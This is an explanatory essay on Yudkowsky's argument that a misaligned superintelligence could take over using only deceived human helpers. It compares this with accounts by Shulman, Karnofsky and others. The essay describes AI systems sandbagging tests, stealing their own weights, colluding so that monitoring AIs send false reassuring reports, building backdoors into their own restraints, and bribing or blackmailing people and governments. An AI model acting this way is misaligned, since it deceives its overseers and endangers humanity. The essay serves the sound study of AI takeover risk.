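# Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a misaligned AI would need only unwitting human helpers, not allies

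## What Yudkowsky says an AI would need from people

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on those dangers. For about two decades he has argued that an AI much more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone on Earth. As part of this case, he argues that such an AI would need very little human help. He thinks a few people who do not know whom they are working for would be enough, and that no government, company or movement would have to take the AI's side. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make the wider case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

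An AI is misaligned if its goals differ in important ways from what its makers and users intended. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking, including science and persuasion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that they use a similar definition, an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. Takeover means that AIs gain power over the world that humans can no longer take back. It need not mean extinction, though in Yudkowsky's shorter scenarios the two happen at almost the same time.

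### The roles people could play

Suppose a burglar wants to get into a house. A locksmith opens the door because the burglar claims to have lost his keys. A night watchman leaves the gate open because the burglar is blackmailing him. A driver brings a van in return for a third of the takings, and will go home if the burglar tries to cut his share. A neighbour sees the van and rings the police.

The locksmith is an unwitting helper. For an AI, this is a person who does something it needs without knowing that an AI is behind it, or without knowing what it is for. The watchman is a knowing accomplice, who knows whom he is working for but has no power to bargain over the outcome. The driver is an ally, someone who knowingly takes a side in return for something and could withdraw. An ally can also be a whole state or company. The neighbour is an opponent, even if she doesn't know who the burglar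 is. Of the three helpers, only the driver has any leverage. A burglar who needs him has to offer him something worth having and keep him content until the job is over.

The AI in Yudkowsky's scenarios often bribes or blackmails people, who are unwitting only in that they don't know whom they are working for. They may think it is a criminal or a rival firm. Someone paid to do an odd job knows that somebody wants it done. Someone being blackmailed knows that he is being forced, and can guess that the purpose is bad. He therefore has a strong reason to go to the police, while someone who believes an innocent cover story has none.

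### The DNA story from 2008 to 2023

The oldest scenario comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagines a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people inside would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human brain, which he argues the laws of physics allow, would be in the same position, since it would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Human hands would be as slow for the AI as the mechanical arms are for the people in the box, so it would use them for as short a time as possible, to get tools that work at its own speed.

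His candidate for those tools is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built with atomic precision that could make other machines, including copies of themselves. The AI first learns to design proteins that do a chosen job. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make DNA to order. It also finds at least one person online who will receive the vials and mix them because the AI has paid them, blackmailed them or fooled them with "the right background story". The mixture forms a crude first machine, which builds better ones.

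The laboratory staff and the couriers fill an ordinary order for an ordinary fee. The AI pays, threatens or deceives the person who does the mixing. Yudkowsky's wording leaves open whether a paid or blackmailed helper knows that an AI is at the other end, so on a strict reading this person could be a knowing accomplice. The AI would need him only briefly, since Yudkowsky puts the whole process at "imaginably, on the order of a week" from the moment the AI can solve the protein problem. After that, he writes, it need not bother with "marching robot armies or blackmail or subtle economic coercion".

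At this point the AI would be what Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls self-sufficient. In an interview with Collier, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems joined to mines, factories and robots so that they need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep growing. If a plague killed every human, the systems would keep the power stations running, repair what broke and expand. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology would give an AI this self-sufficiency in a very compact form.

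In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), Yudkowsky retells the story. The AI gets onto the internet, sends off its DNA sequences, and bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix the proteins. The helper does only this one job. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. This version makes the helper's ignorance explicit, leaves out blackmail, and gives no figure for how long the process takes. Yudkowsky uses the story to support a broader claim that a system with enough cognitive power and some reasonable channel to the world could build up overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure".

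In *AGI Ruin*, he next lists ways an AI could be dangerous enough that humanity gets no second try, and the role people play differs among them. One AI can get online without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together. Another can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, without needing to hire anyone. A third has its owners' permission to build nanotechnology, so its helpers are its own operators, who know they are working with an AI but are mistaken about its goals. Yudkowsky also mentions an AI smart enough to "treat humans as manipulable machinery", which could use any two-way line to a person to get labour without agreeing to terms.

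Yudkowsky gives the scenario one sentence in his March 2023 TIME article, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He points out that laboratories will make proteins on demand from emailed DNA strings, which would let an AI "initially confined to the internet" build artificial life forms or go straight to molecular manufacturing. This version leaves out the helper who mixes the proteins, probably for lack of space, since the sentence is there to show that an AI on a computer need not stay on it. The only people left are the laboratory staff, and he does not discuss what they know or how long the AI needs them. His remark in the same article that the technology "can have no true owner" and would kill Americans and Chinese alike is more relevant to the question of allies. If he is right, a state that backed a misaligned superintelligence would gain nothing lasting,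 whatever the AI had promised.

### Sable's many helpers

The story of Sable, which fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, involves by far the most people of any scenario. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, and its engineers are the first people the AI deceives. Sable could prove a famous mathematical conjecture during a test but holds back, because "that would earn Sable more attention than it wants". AI in Context, which made a video retelling, quotes this line from the book in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies of the AI steal the file of numbers that makes up the model, and one copy starts running unwatched on 2,000 specialised chips.

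SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the people Sable uses. Sable befriends lonely people and works for employers as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for the job interview, and they pay it wages. Human proxies front its social media accounts, and an intermediary installs advanced robots in a remote barn. Sable bribes researchers, influences lobbyists, funds questionable foreign laboratories and gives criminal organisations sophisticated tools. It also uses an AI cult. One of the cult's dares leads some neighbours to play the bagpipes, which contributes to the series of accidents that lets an engineered virus spread.

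Neither SuperSummary nor Kraus describes a helper who knows he is working for an escaped AI. The employers clearly do not know. The researcher arrested over the virus says he was trying to cure diseases at his AI's suggestion, so by his own account he knew an AI was involved but was wrong about the purpose of the work. The cult is the least clear case. Its members presumably know they are following some AI, but that does not mean they know about Sable or get anything from it in return.

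People outside the scheme are also unaware of the AI's role. According to Kraus, the intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI during a plague that lasts for years. He finds this implausible in a world where AI has advanced so far. The objection has some force, because unwitting helpers would be harder to find and keep if the public were already looking for rogue AIs. It is weaker against the DNA story, in which the AI has to keep its secret from very few people for about a week.

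The last and largest group of helpers is the people who turn to AI for a cure after the virus gives them cancer. Sable releases the virus knowing that they will do this, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains. In SuperSummary's account, the world devotes all its AI chips to running a smaller version of Sable, which designs a treatment for each patient. Within six months, a tenth of humanity is dead. The resulting labor shortage ends all resistance to automation, and factories begin to make humanoid robots. Everyone involved gladly relies on the AI without knowing that it caused the emergency. The person with the beaker, by contrast, doesn't know that an AI is involved at all.

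Sable depends on human institutions for about three years. It chooses a disease over a quicker weapon partly because it still needs data centres and the people who maintain them, and a shrinking population keeps running the infrastructure alongside the robots. Then Sable learns enough about its own workings to rewrite itself and rapidly becomes a superintelligence. In roughly another week it has molecular tools that make both the people and their machines unnecessary. The week from the 2008 scenario therefore remains, but it now follows a much longer wait. Sable is not yet a superintelligence during that wait, which largely explains why it needs so many people for so long.

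On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone directly from the opening of Chapter 7 to Chapter 9, skipping Chapter 8, where nearly all the helpers appear.

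### The DNA story as a lower bound

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls his story of an AI sending off for proteins "my lower-bound model", meaning that it marks the least a superintelligence could do. He does not predict that an AI will take that route. If a human can think of a plan that would work, a superintelligence can think of one at least as good. He reasoned the same way in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. A week at a millionfold speed-up is some 19,500 years of thought, and with that long to think he might find a better route himself. An AI that found one path closed would look for another. He also warned in the chapter that each added detail makes a story less probable but more convincing to readers. He and Soares likewise treat only the ending of the Sable story as a prediction. In a comparison quoted by SuperSummary, they say that nobody can foresee the chess program Stockfish's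 moves in a game against a human, but that predicting the human will lose is "an easy call".

A lower bound on what the AI can do is also an upper bound on the help it needs. If the DNA plan would work, one deceived person and some ordinary commercial services are enough, and a superintelligence never has to depend on more than that. If any step would fail, the plan sets no bound, and whether the nanotechnology is feasible is disputed. Yudkowsky can reply that there are other routes, as he did in 2008, but that reply rests on a general view of what intelligence can achieve, to which the DNA plan adds no support.

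### Allies as unnecessary, not impossible

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would not need allies, but he does not claim that it would never use them. In his 2008 chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he lists AIs that "lead political power blocs", along with AIs that file patents and play the stock market, as examples of what people imagine when they think of an AI as a very gifted human. He considers that picture far too tame. A few pages later, though, he sketches a case in which the first AI to absorb the internet holds back its rivals by "economic domination or covert action or blackmail or supreme ability at social manipulation". An AI could hardly dominate an economy without some people knowing they were doing business with it. Sable also takes whatever human help is available, cultivating lobbyists and equipping criminals.

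To prove Yudkowsky wrong, a critic would therefore have to show that an AI without backers such as governments would probably fail. An AI that won by recruiting a government would not disprove his view. If he is right, a superintelligence would remain about as dangerous even if every government and company refused an AI's offers.

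## The argument that a few deceived helpers are enough

Yudkowsky's scenarios rest on an argument with five steps. He states some of them outright, and a reader has to supply the others.

1. An AI with a channel to the world, such as internet access, can get small physical jobs done. Yudkowsky states this in *AGI Ruin*.
2. The jobs are few and look ordinary to the people who do them. His stories illustrate this, but as a general claim it is a reconstruction.
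3. The jobs give the AI technology that replaces human infrastructure, including the people who run it. He states this too.
4. From then on, people have nothing the AI needs. He states this as well.
5. Allies bring costs that unwitting helpers do not, because they can demand a share, betray the plan or raise the alarm. This is a reconstruction.

Yudkowsky comes closest to laying out every step of the argument in remarks that Mayer quotes in an online comment. He says an AI would want fast, reliable infrastructure, and that if it starts out connected to the internet, an easy way to build some is "to get humans to do things". Once it has tiny factories, "you don't need the humans anymore", and the rest of the world need not find out in the meantime.

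If the first four steps hold, a superintelligence can manage without allies. The claim about the drawbacks of having allies is meant to explain why it would prefer to do without them.

### Hiring hands

Few people would now dispute that an AI can find someone to run an errand. The website RentAHuman lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Workers on the site know that their customer is an AI but may not know what the job is for. If such hiring becomes common, an AI will not need to pose as a human, and workers will have no reason to be alarmed when they learn that an AI is paying them.

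It is harder to say whether the AI would need only a few jobs done. Suppose each job carries a 1% chance that somebody becomes suspicious and sets off an investigation that stops the plan. The AI would have a 90% chance of remaining undetected after ten jobs, 37% after a hundred, and 5% after three hundred. The 1% is invented, and a superintelligence might do much better. But the calculation shows why an argument about helpers quickly becomes one about chemistry. The more physical work the technology takes, the more helpers the AI needs, and the more likely it is to be caught. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *AGI Ruin* about destroying the world's AI chips, writing that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at it because people would notice.

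### The case from biology

Yudkowsky's usual example of the technology is molecular nanotechnology. He and Soares defend it at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with algae, which already show that small, solar-powered, self-copying factories are possible. An alga can be a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It runs on sunlight and copies itself, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Like every living cell, it contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and string small molecules called amino acids together into proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a ribosome to a 3D printer because it makes a different protein when given different instructions. Proteins can in turn steer other materials into place, which is how bodies make bone and plants make wood.

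They then argue that biology falls far short of what physics allows. A protein is a chain folded into a shape and held there mostly by weak forces, which they liken to static cling. They estimate that these forces are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps thousands of times weaker. Evolution favored such weak material because a random change to a loosely folded protein often produces another protein that still works, slightly differently, and natural selection needs a supply of these variants. Evolution also cannot make five changes at once if each is useless without the other four. An engineer can, and can also use stronger materials, as in aircraft, which carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can.

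Yudkowsky and Soares draw on Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) for an idea of what such an engineer might build. The book works out what machines could do if their makers could put individual atoms where they wanted. In 1998 Robert Freitas applied the same approach to an artificial red blood cell and calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might well fail, but they think some design would succeed. They think ribosomes offer a way to start, because ribosomes make proteins that could build the first crude tools, and those tools could build better ones.

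Algae, however, only make more algae. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, an essay written for the effective altruism movement, points out that nature offers no comparable proof that complex manufacturing with atomic precision is possible. An AI that runs on computer chips also needs a way to make and power them. If it used a weapon to kill everyone before it could maintain its own hardware, it would soon stop running. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a physically possible machine could still be beyond an early superintelligence. Their "best guess" is that it would not be, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and that testing would not take very long.

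### What happened when people tried diamond

In *AGI Ruin*, the machines that kill everyone are "diamondoid bacteria", tiny replicators made of something like diamond. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle tried to take the first steps towards such machinery. They began collaborating on a factory that would assemble diamond-like structures piece by piece, and hoped to finish three of their four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

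Nearly everything they published was theory, and some of it was discouraging. In simulations, the tools meant to carry carbon atoms into place fused together when they met. The one experimental group on the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of its surface, and switched to silicon. The project seems to have petered out in the early 2010s. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

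We can't infer much from this about what a superintelligence could do, because the collaboration was small and short of money, and there are many materials besides diamond. If I were defending the critics, I would draw a narrower conclusion.

 The obstacle that stopped the Nottingham group was a practical one, which years of calculation by capable theorists had not brought to light.

Critics have also attacked the comparison with static cling. Strong bonds run the whole length of a protein chain, and in some proteins they also pin the folds together. Yudkowsky replied that a structure breaks at its weakest joint, so steel beams fastened with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He did withdraw a version of the claim that implied living things make no use of strong bonds. Weak bonds are also useful, which is a more awkward point for him. Many proteins work by gripping a molecule lightly,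 changing it and letting go, and a tool that can only grip tightly has trouble letting go. Stronger materials would therefore bring design problems that biology does not have.

### How many experiments it would take

The strongest objection to the beaker story is that the AI would need information it could get only from experiments. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every part on it, but nobody has studied the parts of nanomachines that well. Physicists know the underlying laws, but they can do exact calculations only for the smallest systems, so they use approximations and check them against experiments. On this view, even a superintelligence would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed, possibly for years, and one deceived person with some vials could not do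 that work.

Yudkowsky answers that he has heard this kind of doubt before. In 2008 people told him that not even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He thought this was the hardest step on the way to nanotechnology, and claimed only that an AI could solve it for proteins chosen because they were easy to predict. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general with high accuracy. He says the critics' reasoning would have ruled that out as well.

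This is a good reply to the claim that the calculations are impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that the data are missing. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and no such database exists for nanomachines. Knowing a protein's shape also leaves a good deal unknown about what it does.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a fast mind must sometimes wait for experiments. They compare this to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and an hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car can cut it to less than an hour. They think a superintelligence could also reduce the time spent on experiments. It could find the answer in old data, devise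 a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

One of their examples fits better than the other. Einstein completed his theory of general relativity in 1915, four years before its famous eclipse test, and it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. That shows how much a good thinker can get out of existing observations, but Einstein was not trying to build anything. The Human Genome Project is a closer comparison. It finished two years early because its scientists kept improving their methods, but it still took thirteen years.

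Recent work with AI suggests that few rounds of testing may be needed when the problem is familiar. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that its model had designed antibodies, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 52 targets. With at most 20 designs per target, a single round of testing found a working antibody for half the targets. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, directing an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. That took six rounds and more than 36,000 separate tests. Both results fit the supplement's claim that thought and parallel testing can save time. But they concern proteins, which biologists already know a great deal about, and neither comes close to producing a new kind of machine that copies itself.

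Nobody has a good estimate of how difficult that harder task is. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that people have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They suggest asking whether a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build nanotechnology within a few years. If so, a superintelligence surely could too; if not, the two sides would at least know which further abilities they disagree about.

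### If nanotechnology fails

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's case does not depend on their guess about nanotechnology. They expect a superintelligence to win without it, and they wrote the Sable story so that the takeover does not require building things atom by atom. This may be a fair defence of the book's argument that humanity would lose. It is a weaker defence of the claim that a few deceived helpers would be enough, because without nanotechnology Sable needs employers, criminals, lobbyists and eventually most of the world's population.

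Robots are the obvious substitute. In the interview with Collier, Cotra asks whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots could get by with a few thousand people doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and following an AI's instructions through earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered all over the world. If a machine in a Chilean mine needs a person to work on it, someone has to be at that mine. He also doubts that people would put up with the arrangement. Cotra mentions a middle course, in which AIs direct people and robots in laboratory research until it yields small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's route, except that it includes the experiments his leaves out.

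Robots could multiply quickly once there were enough of them. Denain and Ho cite work by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks. Getting to that point is the slow part, but an AI might not have to deceive many people individually to get there. Companies already want to automate mines and chip factories because it would be profitable, as Cotra points out about chips. If their engineers were building what a misaligned AI needed, they would be helping it unwittingly, for their own reasons.

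So the argument can hold without nanotechnology, but the AI would then need a great many helpers for years. During that time it would have to keep people's trust, or at least avoid giving them a reason to switch it off.

### When people have nothing to sell

Some economists' reasoning suggests that people would always have something to offer. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can concentrate on what it does best. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this reasoning assumes both parties will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

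Suppose a person lives off a field and does work worth 5 units a year to an AI. If the AI could cover the field with machines that produce 50 units a year, it would gain more by taking the field than by trading with the person, however little the person was paid.

This matters only if the AI wants the field. Yudkowsky raises this question himself, and his short answer is that OpenAI would consider an AI content with one small solar panel in the woods a failure and build another. That is a reason to expect ambitious AIs, but an ambitious AI might still care about people a little and leave them a field. This step therefore also relies on Yudkowsky's wider case that such an AI is very unlikely to come about by accident.

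### Deceived helpers compared with allies

An AI that wants an ally has to reveal itself before it knows whether its offer will be accepted. A government that refuses still learns that a rogue AI exists and is looking for backers, whereas a laboratory that refuses an odd order learns only that the order was odd. Allies who accept know what their help is worth, so they can demand more halfway through or sell the secret to a rival. They may also realize that the AI will have no reason to keep its promises once it no longer needs them, and ask for guarantees that are awkward to give.

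Deceived helpers have weaknesses of their own. Someone who doesn't know there is a secret has no reason to keep it, and may mention his strange new job to a friend who is sharper than he is. He can't spot a mistake that would ruin the plan, because he doesn't know what the plan is. He may also become suspicious, but he could tell the police only about a parcel, a payment and a cover story. These look like the traces of an ordinary fraud, and the AI can find somebody else while the police investigate. His report endangers the plan mainly when someone combines it with other reports.

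An ally, by contrast, has his own reasons to keep quiet. A powerful one can call off an investigation, or provide a laboratory and a power supply for years, which no stranger acting on a cover story can do. Whether an ally or a group of deceived helpers is safer for the AI therefore depends on how long the work takes. Suppose an ally has a 20% chance of giving the AI away, and each deceived helper has the 1% chance used earlier. Ten helpers are then safer than the ally, with a combined risk of about 10%, but a hundred helpers bring the risk to 63%.

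## Takeover accounts in which AIs win human allies

An AI might risk approaching an ally if it had no time to do everything in secret. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about AI takeover since the 2000s, describes such a case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, developers use many AIs to check on one another, but every one of them would join a takeover if it saw a good chance, so none reports the rest. The AIs also write much of the software meant to restrain them, and they leave themselves ways around it. From then on, the developers get reassuring reports whatever the AIs are doing.

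If the AIs can wait after that, they hardly need allies. Governments that distrust each other build robot factories and automated armies with the AIs' help, until one day an army disobeys an order. The people who built it are unwitting helpers, as in Yudkowsky's stories, but there are many more of them.

Shulman's deals belong to a different scenario, in which the AIs act before those robots exist. They might act early because newer models with other goals would soon replace them, or because waiting longer would give people more chances to uncover the plot. Even in this scenario, he has the AIs start with deception. They could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea's government does, and use it to hire people online, including criminals, "under false appearances". But he doesn't think anyone can build a national army with a few tens of billions in stolen money, so the AIs would need a country's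 help.

### An offer to a country that is behind

If the United States and its allies lead in AI, a misaligned AI that has taken over its own servers could send a copy of itself abroad and contact the leaders of North Korea, Russia or China. It could offer the technology their country needs to catch up in exchange for physical infrastructure and workers to build robots and data centres that the AI would control. Shulman thinks the knowledge in such an AI might be worth as much as the rest of the planet.

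The government can check some of what the AI delivers, such as a new technology, by seeing whether it works. If it refuses the offer, the leading powers will carry on, and some other government may accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks it has a 60% chance of staying independent if every country refuses, a 10% chance if it refuses and a rival accepts, and a 30% chance if it accepts. It does better to refuse unless it thinks a rival is more than 60% likely to accept. The AI would therefore want each government to believe that the others were wavering.

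Patel asked what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Such a government would have only the AI's word about what would happen once the AI no longer needed its workers. Shulman granted that there would be trust issues but thought the AI would still have arguments to make. It might say that it never voted for the officials it is supposed to obey. It might also say, perhaps truthfully, that treating its friends well afterwards would require very little of it.

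The AI could also threaten governments. If it had a biological weapon able to kill most people, governments would hesitate to bomb its data centres, much as nuclear powers hesitate to attack each other. It might also use hacking to track individual leaders and threaten them. A government that gives in to such threats is closer to a knowing accomplice than to an ally, because it can't safely withdraw. Patel suggested a variant in which the AI pretends to be a crime syndicate that can't rent servers in the ordinary way. The government would then be an unwitting helper, so the deal would fit Yudkowsky's account as well as Shulman's.

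### Cortés and the Aztecs

Shulman's main precedent is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. He credits the comparison to someone then working at OpenAI, evidently the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army at most. Afterwards, the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and subjugated them too.

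The other two cases are similar. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, and later ruled through puppets and allied Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand European soldiers at a time and the help of local allies, sometimes against opponents who had more cannons than he did.

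Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain this. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before and the locals had not. An AI with a comparable edge would not need miraculous technology. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. When it ends, the advisers turn out to be in charge.

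Readers objected that smallpox was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's case supports him, since neither plague nor civil war played a part in it.

A bigger problem for the analogy may be that the Tlaxcalans, who sheltered Cortés and joined his war, had never seen a European conquest, whereas any government that received an AI's offer could read about what happened to them. The government might still accept, even if it saw that the bargain would probably end badly for everyone, because it expected a rival to accept first. That is enough for Shulman's argument that human factions could do much of the work of subjugating humanity while each tried to protect itself.

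The conquest also shows that the number of allies needed depends on the size of the advantage. Cortés needed so many because his advantage was small. Shulman points out that an AI which makes its allies stronger needs fewer of them. He cites the opening battles of the Iraq wars, in which American forces destroyed something like a hundred times what they lost, largely because their weapons were accurate. AIs could improve an ally's targeting further, find its enemies' hidden submarines and disable their computers. One or two countries might quickly become too dangerous to attack. The AI might not need local collaborators to keep order afterwards, since it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones.

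Taken far enough, this reasoning leads to Yudkowsky's position that the AI needs no allies. Shulman more or less accepts that. He says takeover would be much easier than by any of the routes he describes if an AI could design biological machinery that copied itself and did physical work. He concentrates on the other routes because they need less new technology and people have discussed them less.

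### AIs no cleverer than people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumes even less capable AIs in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. They are about as capable as skilled humans working remotely. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he reckons that the computing power needed to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and pay for more copies.

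The AIs are vulnerable because people can switch off their servers. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run computers and build military equipment without interference. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, using inventions and business advice from the AIs. The headquarters would officially belong to humans, so the authorities would struggle to see what was going on. The AIs could also make a deal with a government to defend the site. Eventually the headquarters would be dangerous enough that other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small states.

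Karnofsky uses "allies" loosely. He says the AIs could recruit them by deception, by blackmail, or by honestly promising to treat them better once AIs are in charge. Only people who accept such a promise are allies in the stricter sense. Those who are deceived could rent a building for the AIs without learning who would use it. His argument would hold even if every recruit were deceived, so it does not show that AIs at this level would need anyone to take their side. On his account, they would still need people for longer than Yudkowsky's superintelligence would, because they have no quick way to replace human industry and must keep the headquarters running until they do.

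A later essay, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, criticises Karnofsky for leaving out geopolitics. The AIs in his scenario turn on their employers in a world where states are presumably watching each other's AI projects closely. That scrutiny could make it harder for the AIs to hide a headquarters, although a state at odds with its neighbours is also the most likely to host one.

### Humans and AIs on both sides

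Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, doubts that there will be a contest between humanity and AIs. He thinks AIs will have different goals, just as people do, so he expects future conflicts to set some AIs against others, with humans divided between the camps. In a debate about an AI that escapes from OpenAI and joins North Korea, he said that such an AI is aligned with North Korea, whose government would see an AI loyal to the United States as just as misaligned.

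This works if the AI shares North Korea's goals. But Shulman's AI wants robots and data centres under its own control, and uses North Korea to get them. That would put the country in the same position as the Tlaxcalans, with the AI misaligned with both sides. Barnett's opponent in the debate also noted that the escape was a technical failure by OpenAI, which had not meant to build an AI that would defect. Making peace between human groups would leave the AI with nobody to defect to, but may be harder than fixing the AI.

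Barnett's picture fits a common view among social scientists that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a bargain would, whatever their goals. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but is less reassured. Bargains fail when neither side can judge the other's strength, and AI capabilities are hard to measure. They also fail when one side can't commit to a deal, for instance because it is growing stronger and will be able to break it later. An AI's human allies would face this commitment problem as much as its enemies would.

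It may not always be clear who leads such an alliance. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, proposes that people stop sorting dangers into misuse by humans and misalignment of AIs. As AIs become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful on its own, and after that first instruction the two dangers look much the same. Ngo instead uses the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. He thinks that those trying to stop it will usually not need to know which members are in charge. That is sensible advice for the defenders, but a government deciding whether to join the coalition would mainly want to know who is in charge.

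### Whether AIs would side with each other

Yudkowsky thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences, they would look for allies among themselves. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines twenty of them with different goals and says the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They could tell whether a promise would hold by reasoning about each other's code, which humans can't do. Having one AI inspect another's designs would fail for the same reason. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any inspector that let a dangerous design through.

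Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter why many AIs could not keep each other in check, so that the law still worked. Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences would "form a natural coalition that excludes mammals", so there would be a balance of power but people would have no part in it. D'Angelo said that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other far more than with their clients, yet the courts mostly function. Yudkowsky answered, "Lawyers combined cannot casually exterminate nonlawyers". D'Angelo said that lawyers wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, and said that building an AI that wouldn't want to exterminate people is the alignment problem.

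AIs may not need to read each other's code to form a coalition. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet all the time and understand each other's hints, while the tribe gets only an occasional audience. By the time one power has considered the tribe's offer, the other has heard of it and made that power a better one. A reply to the essay suggests instead that AIs that care somewhat about people would ally around that concern, and the rest would form a bloc out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. That requires some of the strongest AIs to be partly aligned, which Yudkowsky does not expect.

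*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a sceptical essay by the economist Robin Hanson, set off a related argument. Kokotajlo again defended Yudkowsky's claim by pointing to colonial history, in which European powers often fought each other but still divided up other people's land. He expects each AI faction to win human followers with false promises, until the AIs settle their differences and get rid of the humans. He also compared AIs ganging up on people to humans ganging up on horses. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out each serving a particular horse. People do build AIs and put them to work for particular owners, which might keep the AIs from uniting.

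Kokotajlo answered by imagining an Atlantis whose people hire more and more Europeans but forbid themselves to learn European science. After three centuries, the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans a hundred to one and run the economy. He doesn't think the Atlanteans would be safe just because the Europeans started as servants. But the Europeans in his story can already act as a group, which was the point in dispute.

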